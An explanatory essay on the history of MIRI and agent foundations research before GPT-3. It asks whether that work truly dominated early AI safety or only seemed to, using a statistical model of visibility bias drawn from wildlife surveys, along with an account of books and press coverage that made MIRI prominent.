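# Did agent foundations dominate early AI safety research? Visibility and the field's share of work before GPT-3

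## Agent foundations, MIRI and the field before GPT-3

AI safety research aims to prevent artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Much of it concerns alignment, the problem of building AI systems that reliably pursue goals people would endorse. Agent foundations is an approach to alignment that uses mathematics and philosophy to study idealised agents, which are simplified models of systems that hold beliefs and choose actions to reach their goals. It aims to clarify what aligning a very powerful AI would require. The main centre for this research was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000.

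According to many accounts, agent foundations made up most of AI safety research, or led it, until large language models arrived. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in mid-2020, is a convenient end point for this "dominance claim". The two decades before GPT-3 divide into a formative period from 2000 to 2014, when a few small organisations worked on the dangers of very advanced AI, and a growth period from 2015 onward, when university groups and company laboratories joined them. The size of the field in either period depends on how one defines it. A narrow definition includes only research motivated by the risks of very advanced AI, while a wide one includes all research on making AI systems safe and reliable.

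### What agent foundations studies

MIRI set out its technical programme in December 2014, in an overview with six supporting papers, but gave the overview the title "Agent Foundations" only in July 2016. According to a later note in MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014), it did so because it was about to start a second agenda and wanted to tell the two apart. Issawiki's *Agent foundations* explains that the term at first covered everything in the 2014 programme, including how to make an AI accept correction and how to teach it human values. MIRI itself worked mostly on the programme's more abstract topics, such as decision theory, logical uncertainty and self-reference, and the dispute over dominance is about those topics.

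*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) uses the prisoner's dilemma to show what is hard about decision theory. Two players choose, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each scores 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector scores 5 and leaves the other player with 0. Suppose also that the players are identical computer programs with no randomness in them. An agent that reasons in the standard causal way holds the other player's move fixed while it compares its own options, because nothing it does can physically affect that move. Defecting then scores 5 instead of 3 if the copy cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the copy defects. So the agent defects, its copy does the same, and each scores 1. But identical programs choose alike, so the only possible results are 3 each or 1 each,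 and an agent that took this into account would cooperate.

One such case is easy enough to work out, but nobody had a general rule. It was unclear whether another program still counts as a copy if it runs the same algorithm in a different programming language, or matches the agent's choices only 98 percent of the time. The underlying difficulty is that an agent comparing its options has to ask what would happen if its program produced an output that it does not in fact produce, and no satisfactory theory of these "logical counterfactuals" existed. Soares and Fallenstein thought the problem mattered in practice, since real agents will deal with others who predict them well but imperfectly. They could point to one partial success from 2014, a set of programs that read each other's source code and base their moves on what they can prove about the opponent. Some of these programs cooperate reliably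 without being exploitable.

Logical uncertainty is a related problem. Standard probability theory assumes that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. A real reasoner can know the complete design of a machine and still not know what the machine will do, because working it out would take too long. It can also be uncertain about a mathematical statement that nobody has proved or refuted, and what probability it should assign to that statement is an open question. Self-reference becomes a problem when an agent designs a smarter successor. The agent might try to argue that the successor's reasoning is sound because it works the same way as the agent's own, which is sound. Results in logic going back to Gödel show that a formal system that argues this way is inconsistent.

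Soares and Fallenstein argued for doing this work first, even though it looks remote from building anything. They held that tests alone cannot justify trust in a system smarter than its testers, because a powerful search finds solutions nobody imagined. They cited a 2002 experiment in which an evolutionary algorithm, set to design an oscillator, turned the tracks of a circuit board into a radio and picked up signals from nearby computers. In their view, trust requires knowing exactly what problem the system is supposed to solve and why this particular system solves it. The second has to wait until the system exists, but theorists can start on the first immediately.

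Soares and Fallenstein wanted to do for intelligence in general what Claude Shannon had done for chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere mechanism could play the game, since no move follows of necessity from the position on the board. In 1950 Shannon described an ideal player that searches the whole tree of possible moves. No computer could run that search, but without the idea of it, it would be hard to explain why a practical shortcut should work. Soares and Fallenstein conceded that applications have often come before theory in the history of technology, and claimed only that the order matters where mistakes could kill people.

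They also chose their topics partly because few others were working on them. For example, the agenda leaves out program verification, which they considered crucial, because an active research community was already working on it. The agenda is therefore a poor guide to what other researchers were doing.

### The formative period, 2000 to 2014

Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded MIRI, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky later came to believe that this assumption was completely wrong. According to its strategy update (MIRI, 2024), the institute turned to alignment, then called "the Friendly AI problem", around 2003.

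For most of the following decade, research was a sideline. According to MIRI's *2013 in Review*, the institute was just Yudkowsky until 2004, and by 2006 most of its effort went into outreach. This included the Singularity Summit, an annual conference, and the Sequences, Yudkowsky's long series of essays on reasoning. MIRI's published work on Friendly AI by the end of 2012 consisted of a few non-technical works, some philosophical writing on decision theory and three "somewhat technical" papers, although Yudkowsky had done a good deal more that remained unpublished. In a fundraising appeal, MIRI (2025) described technical research as its main focus from 2000 to about 2022, but the 2013 review and the 2024 update both put outreach or community-building first from 2006 to 2012. The 2013 review deserves more weight because it is more detailed and was written much closer to the events.

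In a strategy post in April 2013, MIRI (2013) announced that it would cut back on outreach and put research on the mathematics of Friendly AI first. It had already passed the Singularity Summit to another organisation and spun off its rationality training courses. MIRI reasoned partly that the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge could now do outreach better because they had the prestige of their universities. It also considered strategic research, meaning work on how AI might develop and what to do about it, but judged that very few people could do it well and that academics tended to distrust the assumptions behind it. A clearly stated mathematical problem, by contrast, can interest a mathematician who has no worries about AI. The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers commented on one draft result within hours of MIRI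 posting it on its blog.

The programme was small. In 2013 MIRI held five workshops, which 35 researchers attended, most of them graduate students, postdocs or independent researchers; three held faculty posts. At the end of the year it had five full-time staff, of whom only Yudkowsky was a researcher. Even so, MIRI estimated that it had produced about as much public research on Friendly AI that year as in the previous thirteen combined. Agent foundations was therefore a sustained, published programme only in the last two years of the formative period.

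Under the narrow definition of the field, MIRI had few peers. MIRI's *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014) lists FHI, CSER, the new Future of Life Institute (FLI), the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and a few others as taking over its outreach. *Timeline of AI safety*, a year-by-year outline of the field, adds some smaller organisations, including the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute and AI Impacts. MIRI also planned to leave most strategic research to this circle and spend more of its own money on technical work. If that division of labour held, there is a good case that agent foundations dominated technical research in 2013 and 2014, though mostly because it had little competition.

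The wide boundary includes more research even in these early years. Researchers in machine ethics, who study how to build moral constraints into machines, held their own symposium in 2005. By 2002, computer scientists were publishing on "adjustable autonomy", or how far a machine should act without human approval. For every open problem in Yudkowsky's programme, MIRI could find earlier related work by academics, few of whom had Friendly AI in mind.

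### The growth period, 2015 to 2020

In 2015 FLI brought AI researchers together with people worried about advanced AI at a conference in Puerto Rico, and an open letter on the subject drew wider attention. The same year Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others founded OpenAI, a research laboratory whose stated mission included safety. In 2016 Russell's group at Berkeley launched the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which gave alignment a base in a leading computer science department.

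In June 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) offered machine-learning researchers a different way to start working on AI safety. It defined accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that can emerge from the poor design of real AI systems, and listed five practical research problems, including how to stop a system from causing damaging side effects while it pursues its goal. Its six authors listed affiliations with Google Brain, Stanford, Berkeley and OpenAI, and none listed MIRI.

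DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, also built up a safety team in these years. In 2017, researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI published a method for learning from human preferences. People watch pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour and pick the better one, and a model learns to predict their choices. The agent then trains on that model's scores instead of a hand-written reward. The first agents trained this way performed simple behaviours in toy environments. OpenAI soon applied the method to language models.

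Paul Christiano, who co-wrote both papers, named this kind of work. In November 2016 he described "prosaic AGI", a human-level AI that developers might build with known machine-learning methods, without any fundamentally new ideas about how intelligence works. Prosaic alignment is the work of aligning such an AI. Christiano put the chance of prosaic AGI at more than 10 percent. He thought developers would most likely train it by reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for scoring well on some measure, and nobody knew how to make such a system serve human wishes that are hard to measure. He also argued that researchers could start at once, because existing proposals depended little on details that only the finished AI would reveal.

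Some researchers, especially at MIRI, thought that aligning prosaic AGI was probably infeasible, and that safety required understanding intelligence much more deeply before anyone built it. Christiano replied that it is very hard to show that no solution exists. He added that if the pessimists were right, the world would need to know, because avoiding catastrophe would then depend on coordination. Christiano had close ties to MIRI. He had been a research associate there in 2013, and one of the main results of its early workshops, on probability and the definability of truth, was largely his. *What just happened?*, a critical retrospective whose author joined OpenAI in 2021, treats Christiano's public writings as the main arguments that moved the alignment community toward a more empirical approach, a shift that began around the time OpenAI was founded.

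MIRI's priorities also shifted. Taylor (2016) set out its second agenda, which covered eight research areas concerning advanced machine-learning systems. The wider machine-learning community was already interested in many of these problems. MIRI dropped the agenda after two of its researchers left. From 2017 to 2020, MIRI gave priority to a new, engineering-heavy line of alignment research, most of which it kept private from 2018. Although MIRI was the main home of agent foundations and still had a team working on it, the subject was its first priority for only about four years, from 2013 to 2016.

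Much of the argument between these approaches took place on two websites, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. LessWrong is the discussion site of the rationalist community, a loose movement of people interested in clear reasoning and, very often, in the risks of AI. It grew out of essays Yudkowsky had written for *Overcoming Bias*, a blog started by the economist Robin Hanson in 2006, and MIRI ran it in its early years. Much of the early work on decision theory appeared there and on a MIRI mailing list, often from people MIRI did not employ. The Alignment Forum, a curated site for alignment research, opened alongside LessWrong in 2018. It always carried other work besides agent foundations. In one week of November 2018, it published a reprint of Christiano's case for prosaic alignment and a set of exercises from MIRI researchers on fixed points, which are part of the mathematics behind self-reference.

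By the end of the period, the narrow field had become hard to survey. *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review* links to more than 300 articles, chosen from around 500, on value learning, robustness, interpretability, forecasting and many other topics. Its summary gives decision theory one sentence, in which the reviewer admits to not having followed it closely. The review is one reader's selection, so it can't establish how much decision theory people were writing. It also covers agent foundations elsewhere, under the heading of agents that form part of their own environment. Still, a well-informed researcher could by then write a long survey of alignment that left out decision theory almost entirely.

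### MIRI since GPT-3

In December 2020, half a year after GPT-3, Soares wrote that MIRI's research push of 2017 had "largely failed". MIRI scaled back its alignment research and spent the next two years looking for a better plan. It found one in 2023, after the public and policymakers had responded more sympathetically to ChatGPT and to warnings about extinction than MIRI expected. In January 2024, MIRI announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. It had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, and its main objective became an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI.

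MIRI has kept to that course. By December 2025 it had one team for communications and one for governance, and supported only a small amount of technical alignment research in-house. Yudkowsky and Soares published a bestselling book that year, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In June 2026, MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) listed recent work that included a sample treaty for a worldwide halt to frontier AI development.

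## What "dominated" could mean, and how visibility could mislead

The claim that agent foundations dominated early AI safety research could mean that it had most of the staff, money, output or attention, or that it had the most influence on later work. A line of research can come first on some of these measures and last on others.

Suppose a field has 100 full-time researchers and an annual budget of $20 million, and produces 400 pieces of writing a year. Some of the researchers work on theory, some run experiments and some study policy. The figures in this example are invented.

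| Measure | Theory | Experiments | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 15% | 35% | 50% |
| Money | 10% | 60% | 30% |
| Output (pieces of writing) | 45% | 25% | 30% |
| Attention (outside readers' time) | 60% | 25% | 15% |
| Influence (origin of the ideas still in use ten years later) | 30% | 60% | 10% |

Theorists in this field need little funding beyond their salaries, and they publish many short posts that outsiders like to read. Experimenters spend heavily on computing and publish less, but they produce most of the ideas that last. Policy work employs half of the staff but doesn't lead on any other measure. Someone who knew the field through its posts could conclude in good faith that theory dominated it, while the field's accountant could disagree in good faith because experimenters spend more.

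Theory has the largest share of output here but not a majority, so whether it "dominated" depends on whether the word means leading the field or making up most of it. The answer also depends on the unit of output. Theory produced 45 percent of the pieces, but it would account for only 16 percent of the pages if theory posts averaged 4 pages, experimental papers 20 and policy reports 15.

Staff, money and output measure the work or its funding, and an observer who sees an unrepresentative part of the field can misjudge them. But if someone claims only that agent foundations got most of the attention, evidence that it was unusually visible supports the claim. Influence falls between these cases, because people tend to build on ideas they have come across.

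### Where the idea of visibility bias comes from

Aerial surveys of animals are subject to visibility bias, which *Estimation and Correction of Visibility Bias in Aerial Surveys of Wintering Ducks* (Pearse, Gerard and colleagues, 2008) defines as the failure to detect every animal in the area surveyed. The bias usually produces an undercount, but it can also distort proportions. Adult bull elk keep to dense cover and live in small groups, according to Runnoe's *Helicopter Use in Wildlife Management*, so an uncorrected count includes too few bulls. *Estimation of wildlife population ratios incorporating survey design and visibility bias* (Samuel, Steinhorst and colleagues, 1992) used elk surveys in Idaho to show that such differences in visibility can bias estimates of a herd's sex and age ratios. This is the closest parallel to the question about AI safety research, which is also about proportions.

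The same thing happens outside forests. *Weighted Distributions Arising Out of Methods of Ascertainment* (Rao, 1984) sets out the general mathematics, extending 1934 work by the statistician Ronald Fisher, and includes an example Rao collected from lecture audiences around the world. The 1,206 male students who answered came from families with 3,734 boys and 2,501 girls, so 60 percent of the children were boys. The excess came from how the families were sampled, because a family with three sons had three chances of having one in the lecture hall and a family with only daughters had none. Leaving out the respondents themselves gives 2,528 boys and 2,501 girls, so almost exactly half are boys.

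Economists use the term "visibility bias" for a bias in what people learn about each other. It appears in an October 2013 draft by Han and Hirshleifer, *Visibility Bias in the Transmission of Consumption Norms and Undersaving*. The later model in Han, Hirshleifer and Walden (2019), *Visibility Bias in the Transmission of Consumption Beliefs and Undersaving*, assumes that people notice spending, such as a boat in a neighbour's driveway, more than they notice its absence. It also assumes that they fail to allow for this. The model needs both assumptions because people who knew that spending was more noticeable could adjust for it. People in the model therefore think that others are spending heavily, infer that the future looks good, and save too little. Their own spending then misleads their neighbours in the same way.

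A research field could have a similar loop. If newcomers mistakenly thought the field mainly did theory, and went into theory for that reason, their choices would make the impression partly true.

The perceived share of a kind of research is the fraction of the field that an observer, judging from the work and people that reached them, would infer it makes up. Visibility bias can be defined as the error that arises in this estimate when observers are more likely to see some kinds of work than others.

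### The formula

Let sᵢ be the true share of research line i, and let vᵢ be its relative visibility: how likely an observer is to come across a given piece of it, compared with a given piece of other work. An observer who takes what they see at face value arrives at

perceived share of i = sᵢvᵢ / Σⱼ sⱼvⱼ

The sum in the denominator covers every line of research in the field, so the perceived shares add up to 100 percent. Only the ratios between visibilities affect these shares. The formula is a simple case of Rao's, and with two categories it reduces to the formula Han and colleagues use for spending.

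Suppose a field has produced 200 papers, of which 30 (15 percent) are on theory, and a reader is eight times as likely to come across a theory paper as a paper on another subject. The reader might see 24 of the 30 theory papers and 17 of the other 170. Theory would then make up 24 of the 41 papers seen, or about 59 percent. Even a diligent reader who read nothing false could wrongly conclude that theory was a clear majority of the field. These numbers are not estimates for AI safety.

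Visibility also depends on the observer. In 2018, v for agent foundations may have been well above 1 for someone who read LessWrong and below 1 for someone who went to machine-learning conferences. Rao describes a 1966 survey in Morocco that shows how much the place of observation can matter. Tourists interviewed in hotels reported an average stay of 17.8 days, while those interviewed at the border as they left reported 9.0. The hotel figure was higher because someone who stays twice as long is twice as likely to be in the hotel when the interviewer comes.

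### Running the correction backwards

If observers know how visible things are, they can correct for the bias. Pearse and colleagues put out 81 groups of decoy ducks in Mississippi wetlands and had an observer look for them from a small plane. The observer missed some groups and counted, on average, 78 percent of the decoys in the groups they noticed. Each kind of miss needs its own correction. If an observer has a one-in-two chance of noticing a group and counts 80 percent of the ducks in it, a count of five stands for 5 × 2 × 1.25 = 12.5 ducks. Applying the method to a January 2004 survey raised the estimated number of ducks from about 265,000 to 368,000. It also raised the standard error, which measures the uncertainty of the estimate, by more than half.

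With shares, the correction is easiest to do in odds. A perceived share of 59 percent in the example above corresponds to odds of 120 to 85. Dividing by the visibility of 8 gives 15 to 85, which is the true share of 15 percent. In general, for a perceived share p and a visibility v relative to the rest of the field, the true share is p / (p + v(1 − p)). The answer depends heavily on v:

| Relative visibility of theory | True share implied by a perceived share of 59% |
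|---|---|
| 1 | 59% |
| 2 | 41% |
| 4 | 26% |
| 8 | 15% |
| 16 | 8% |

Depending on visibility, the same impression could arise whether theory made up a majority of the field or only a twelfth of it. If visibility is above about 1.4, theory's true share is below half, so a fairly small difference in visibility is enough to refute the claim that theory made up most of the work. Showing that theory didn't lead takes a larger difference. At a visibility of 2, theory still has 41 percent of the work, which could easily be the largest share if the rest is split among several lines of research.

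v is hard to measure. Pearse and colleagues knew it for ducks because they had placed the decoys themselves. *Visibility Bias and Development of a Sightability Model for Tule Elk* describes a study that used elk with radio transmitters, so the biologists knew which groups were there to be seen. The equivalent for research would be a list of work compiled without regard to how easy it was to find, and a record of which items readers had come across. But a complete list would give the true share directly, so the correction would help only if someone measured visibility in one year, say 2018, and applied the result to a year without such a list.

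That would be risky, because visibility also varies within a category. Laake, Dawson and Hone (2008) point out in *Visibility bias in aerial survey* that one standard method tends to give estimates that are too low when it ignores differences in how easy individual animals are to see. Work in agent foundations varied in the same way. It could include both a popular essay by Yudkowsky and notes from a MIRI workshop, and very different numbers of people would have seen them.

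No adjustment can account for work that had no visibility at all. Rao's example is families in which both parents carry the gene for albinism but no child has the condition. They look like any other family, so they never enter the record. Similarly, a count of publications will miss the private research that made up much of MIRI's work after 2018, and any safety work that companies kept to themselves.

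### Other reasons for overstating the role of theory

Hindsight bias is the tendency, after learning an outcome, to see it as more predictable than it was. Someone who knows how far large language models have come may remember the earlier field as more abstract, or more obviously on the wrong track, than it seemed at the time. Opinions collected after ChatGPT are open to this problem. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. Nine thought the field had relied too much on certain theoretical arguments, and four extended the criticism to its research, mainly past research. Two people pointed to MIRI's reliance on idealised models of agents. Evan Hubinger, a former MIRI researcher, replied that when people were doing this work, there were no highly capable general-purpose models to experiment on. He thought the best work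 was all empirical by the time of the interview, but that this had been much less clear three or four years earlier.

Hindsight bias can only set in once the outcome is known, whereas visibility bias would have distorted people's impressions in 2018 as much as in 2024. Statements from before mid-2020 are therefore better evidence of visibility bias than later recollections, which either bias could have distorted.

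Two people can also disagree without either being mistaken, because they define the field differently. If agent foundations produced 40 papers in some year, that would be half the field under a narrow definition that includes 80 papers, but a tenth under a wide definition that includes 400. Two people who had read all 400 could still disagree until they compared definitions.

Finally, someone may say that agent foundations dominated because its concepts shaped how everyone else thought about the problem. This is a judgement of influence, and it could be correct even if very few people worked on the subject. One way to tell whether someone means this, or was misled by visibility about the amount of work, is to show them a reliable count of staff or papers. Only someone who was misled would have to change their mind.

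### The visibility argument, premise by premise

The argument that visibility misled people about agent foundations has three premises:

1. Theory was more visible to observers than the rest of the field.
2. Observers did not correct for this.
3. The true share of theory was smaller than they believed.

"More visible" in the first premise has to mean that people saw a typical piece of agent foundations work more often than a typical piece of other safety work. If agent foundations got 60 percent of the page views because it made up 60 percent of the posts, its posts were no more visible on average than the others. The premise would be false if page views, citations or reading lists showed that readers came across a typical paper on, for example, robustness as often as a typical paper on decision theory. It could also be true for LessWrong readers but false for machine-learning researchers,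 so it needs to be tested separately for each audience.

*Is the work on AI alignment relevant to GPT*, a LessWrong post written after GPT-3, illustrates how such an impression can form. Its writer does not follow the subject in depth, but sees many posts on alignment and agent foundations "go by" and has seen various papers, some of them from MIRI. From these, the writer notices a "striking disconnect" between the ideas discussed and recent advances in AI. The post is only weak support for the visibility argument, because it describes one reader's experience and the writer limits the criticism to "some work on AI safety".

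There is more evidence on whether people correct for what they don't see, though most of it comes from other subjects. Han and colleagues cite experiments in which people treated a skewed sample as representative. For example, mutual fund companies advertise the funds that have done well, and both novices and finance professionals misread the results because they forget about the funds that weren't advertised. This makes the second premise plausible for casual readers. It is less clear for researchers in a small field, who know many of their colleagues and don't depend on the work they happen to see.

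In 2024, the company AE Studio asked about 125 alignment researchers and 250 effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, for their own views and their guesses about their community's views. According to AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, the alignment researchers were impressively accurate in guessing which research directions their colleagues found promising. The effective altruists were less accurate, expecting their community to rank AI risk and other existential risks highest when it preferred causes such as global health and animal welfare. Their guesses were closer to the distribution of funding than to the community's views, as one would expect if they were judging by what they could see.

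However, the alignment researchers wrongly predicted that their colleagues generally expected artificial general intelligence within five years. The survey measured opinions about research, not amounts of it, and its respondents were volunteers who mostly answered posts on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. It gives some reason to doubt that insiders were badly wrong about their own field, but provides little evidence about outsiders. Evidence from before 2020 would refute the second premise if it showed that people's estimates were close to the truth, or that they routinely allowed for the work they weren't seeing.

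Testing the third premise requires comparing the share people believed agent foundations had with its actual share, using the same period, boundary and measure for both. If a sound count showed that the actual share was at least as high as people believed, the premise would be false. Researchers have counted posts, papers, money and staff for parts of the period, but finding out what people believed is harder.

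If the first two premises are true, the third follows unless some other error pushed people's beliefs the other way. But the three premises together do not show that the dominance claim is false. If theory makes up 60 percent of the work and is 8 times as visible as an equal amount of other work, its perceived share is 92 percent. Observers then overestimate its share, but theory still dominates. Technical research in 2013 and 2014 may have been like this, since MIRI had so little competition.

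### Has anyone asked?

No survey seems to have asked people what share of AI safety research they think agent foundations made up before 2020. AE Studio asked about the state of opinion in 2024. McLean asked about the past, but only whether the community had made any big mistakes. Someone could say that the field relied too much on theory while believing that only a tenth of its researchers did theory. Much of the criticism was also aimed at the arguments for AI risk in Yudkowsky's Sequences and in *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, rather than at agent foundations. McLean approached several people at MIRI, but none was available for an interview.

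A useful survey would have to specify a year, a definition of the field and a measure, and separate people who followed the field at the time from those who arrived later. Even the first group would now rely partly on histories they have read since. Without a survey, the main evidence of what people believed is what they wrote, and "mostly" can mean anything from 51 percent to nearly 100. If each piece of theory work was eight times as visible as a piece of other work, a perceived share of 51 percent would mean a true share of 12 percent, and a perceived share of 95 percent would mean a true share of 70.

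## How MIRI and Yudkowsky became the public face of the field

Before 2020, an outsider could come across AI safety through a Harry Potter story, an internet forum, a bestseller by an Oxford philosopher or a magazine profile. How much they heard about MIRI depended on which of these they read. This writing is evidence about attention, mostly to the narrow field, because nearly all of it concerned AI that might threaten humanity. These examples show a gap in visibility between MIRI and other safety researchers, but nobody has measured the gap by counting readers or press mentions.

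### Essays, fan fiction and a blog

Much of the writing that made Yudkowsky known, including the Sequences, had little to do with agent foundations. *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, which he published in instalments from 2010 to 2015, is a novel whose hero tests his professors' spells with the scientific method. *Judgment day* (McLauchlan, 2025) credits it with making Yudkowsky "internet-famous in the early 2010s" and adds that readers who enjoy it can donate to MIRI. *Silicon Valley's Obsession with the AI Apocalypse* describes one reader who found the novel at 14, read it four times in her teens, and discovered Yudkowsky's warnings about AI when she looked for his other work.

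Someone who arrived this way encountered an author first, then an argument that AI was dangerous, and then, if they kept reading, research that was likely to be MIRI's. Yudkowsky also presented himself as a theorist. In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, an interview on a Scientific American blog, the science writer John Horgan asked him what he told people at parties. Yudkowsky said that, depending on the party, he might call himself a decision theorist or a co-founder of MIRI, or talk about his fiction. Shermer's magazine column *Apocalypse A.I.* takes its account of how an AI catastrophe might unfold from a chapter Yudkowsky wrote in 2008.

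It is hard to tell how far this fame extended. According to Arc, Yudkowsky influenced many people in Silicon Valley, but his writing never found a larger audience. This is consistent with his novel being very popular if most of its readers were young, technically minded and online. Many future safety researchers fit that description, so his readership could have mattered a good deal to the field without being large by newspaper standards.

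MIRI's blog explained what the institute was doing and why. Soares (2018) conceded in *2018 update: our new research directions* that MIRI had always been "much more outreach-oriented than the typical math research group". Its staff put a lot of work into explaining their motives to people who could not follow the proofs. In one dialogue, for example, Yudkowsky imagines a world that tries to land on the Moon before anyone understands calculus or Newton's mechanics. Its engineers would need better concepts before better rockets, and MIRI thought AI developers were in the same position.

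Soares also estimated that outreach, influence and field-building made up a large majority of the world's research activity motivated by the risks of advanced AI. He counted technical work in that majority if researchers had chosen the problem partly to draw others into the field. He named Christiano, then at OpenAI, as someone tackling the core problems directly. But a reader who relied on his account would have concluded that MIRI was one of very few places doing so, however many people worked on safety elsewhere.

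### From MIRI's forum to the Alignment Forum

In March 2015, MIRI opened a public website for technical discussion of the problems in its own agenda and similar ones. MIRI's *Introducing Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum* (2015) lists eight posts written while the site was still private. They include work on logical causality, decision theory and how an agent could safely improve itself. One has machine learning in its title. Christiano wrote one of the eight, so the forum was open to people who later became known for other approaches, but they used it to discuss the kind of question MIRI worked on.

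The team behind LessWrong replaced this site with the AI Alignment Forum in 2018. EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum* dates the trial version to 10 July and the official launch to 29 October. *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta* says the old site was hard to maintain and hard for new researchers to join. The developers also wanted a wider scope, because agent foundations was only "one particular paradigm" and people working in different paradigms needed to talk to each other.

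The trial nevertheless began with a burst of posts from participants in MIRI's summer fellowship, who spent that day writing up their ideas. So many of them posted that one reader asked whether this was the normal volume. The organisers were surprised too, since the same exercise had produced about two posts the year before.

By its official launch, the forum had between 50 and 100 members, from organisations including OpenAI, DeepMind, Berkeley, Oxford and MIRI. It opened with three introductory series. Two MIRI researchers wrote one on embedded agency, which concerns agents that are part of the world they reason about. Rohin Shah of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI compiled one on learning human values, and Christiano wrote the third, on his proposal for training AI systems. In a survey during the trial, 34 people rated how often they would like to see different kinds of research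 on a five-point scale. They gave new theory typical of MIRI or the Berkeley centre an average of 4.4, only slightly higher than the 4.2 they gave machine-learning work typical of OpenAI or DeepMind.

The forum's archive was less balanced than its membership. Habryka (2018) reports in *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* that the developers imported all the content of MIRI's old forum and redirected its web addresses to the new site. Because the old forum was for agent foundations, anyone who later browsed the Alignment Forum for research from 2015 or 2016 would have found a great deal of work on that subject. There was no comparable import of the papers that DeepMind and OpenAI published in those years. The imported posts can also affect any count of the forum's posts.

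The software also widened the audience by automatically copying every new post to LessWrong, where anyone could comment. From late 2018, this gave researchers who posted their technical alignment work a general readership that a conference paper didn't have, whatever their approach.

### Books and magazine features, 2013 to 2020

MIRI was prominent in one of the first popular books on the subject, *Our Final Invention* (2013) by the documentary maker James Barrat. An unpaid adviser to MIRI, who disclosed the connection, wrote in a review for Scientific American that MIRI "is discussed heavily in the book". Peter (2014), reviewing the book on an investor's blog, thought that Barrat was presenting Yudkowsky's ideas in a better organised but less rigorous form. The publisher, Macmillan, includes praise from MIRI's director at the time and one of its former presidents on its page for the book.

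John's critical review names 13 people Barrat drew on, including Peter Norvig, Google's research director, and several researchers who were trying to build general AI. Two of the 13, Yudkowsky and Michael Vassar, came from MIRI's leadership. The Scientific American reviewer's main complaint was that only about half a chapter covered what anyone could do about the danger. A reader would have learned much more about MIRI's warnings than about its mathematics. MIRI had few peers in 2013, so its heavy coverage may have roughly matched its place in the narrow field, without any visibility bias.

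Bostrom's *Superintelligence* reached far more people the following year. It became a New York Times bestseller, and Elon Musk and Bill Gates recommended it. Bostrom took some of its ideas from MIRI. For instance, he discusses at length Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly. But Bostrom directed an institute at Oxford, and journalists who followed up on the book went to see him there.

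MIRI could look small in coverage centered on Bostrom, as it does in *The Doomsday Invention*, Khatchadourian's (2015) long New Yorker profile of him. In tracing the history of the idea, Khatchadourian gives MIRI one sentence, under its old name, and mentions Yudkowsky only as its "primary founder". But he quotes at least nine people who worked in AI research. Some, such as Stuart Russell, took the risk seriously. Others dismissed it, and Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford thought AI of that kind was "eons away".

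These researchers mostly talked about how soon human-level AI might arrive and whether it would be dangerous. Research on making AI safe got much less space. Khatchadourian mentions the 2015 conference in Puerto Rico and Musk's pledge of $10 million in grants for safety research, which academics applied for. At Bostrom's institute, Khatchadourian asked a man working at a whiteboard covered in notation what he was doing. The man said it was a problem in an aspect of AI called "planning", and Khatchadourian left him alone. Readers could therefore learn almost nothing about machine-learning safety from a feature that gave machine-learning researchers plenty of space.

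MIRI had a larger part in Mark O'Connell's *To Be a Machine* (2017), though the book is mainly a series of meetings with transhumanists, according to The New Atlantis' *Lives of the Immortalists*. O'Connell adapted the chapter on AI for Slate as *If Silicon Valley Types Are Scared of A.I., Should We Be?* (2017). It has two main scenes, one with Soares in his bare office at MIRI and one with Russell at Berkeley. O'Connell visits no safety team at an AI company. Russell showed him a 1960 warning by Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, about machines that pursue the wrong purpose too fast for anyone to intervene. Russell compared the problem to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

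Soares told O'Connell at MIRI that fewer than ten people in the world were working full-time on safety and that four of them were in the building. By these figures, MIRI had at least four-ninths of the field. Soares was evidently using a very narrow definition, and he said this shortly after he became MIRI's director in 2015. Slate published it in February 2017, by which time OpenAI and the Center for Human-Compatible AI had both opened and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had appeared. Even if the figure was right when Soares gave it, readers took it as current.

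The British journalist Tom Chivers wrote about the rationalist community in *The AI Does Not Hate You* (2019), which Aaronson, in *Book Review*, called the first book-length examination of it. Chivers talked with many of the community's leading figures, although Yudkowsky would answer only technical questions, by Skype. In a passage reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The AI Does Not Hate You* (2019), Chivers credits the community with making AI risk a mainstream concern. He also sees a small chance that people will one day think Yudkowsky, Bostrom, LessWrong and an older mailing list saved the world. He is crediting them with spreading the warning, which they could have done whatever their share of the research. But the book's subtitle includes the phrase "the Race to Save the World", and a newcomer might well have assumed that the people in the book were the ones doing that work.

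Russell, who had co-written the standard AI textbook and ran a research centre, published *Human Compatible* in the same year. The book gave readers an account of alignment by a leading AI academic whose research programme differed from MIRI's. Russell argued for building machines that start out uncertain about what people want and learn it from their behaviour. Poole reviewed the book together with Chivers's in the Spectator and introduced Russell as "not among the cultists". The phrase suggests that Poole expected readers to associate the subject with the rationalists and felt he had to set Russell apart. As an overview, Poole recommended *Life 3.0* (2017) by the physicist Max Tegmark, another writer from outside MIRI.

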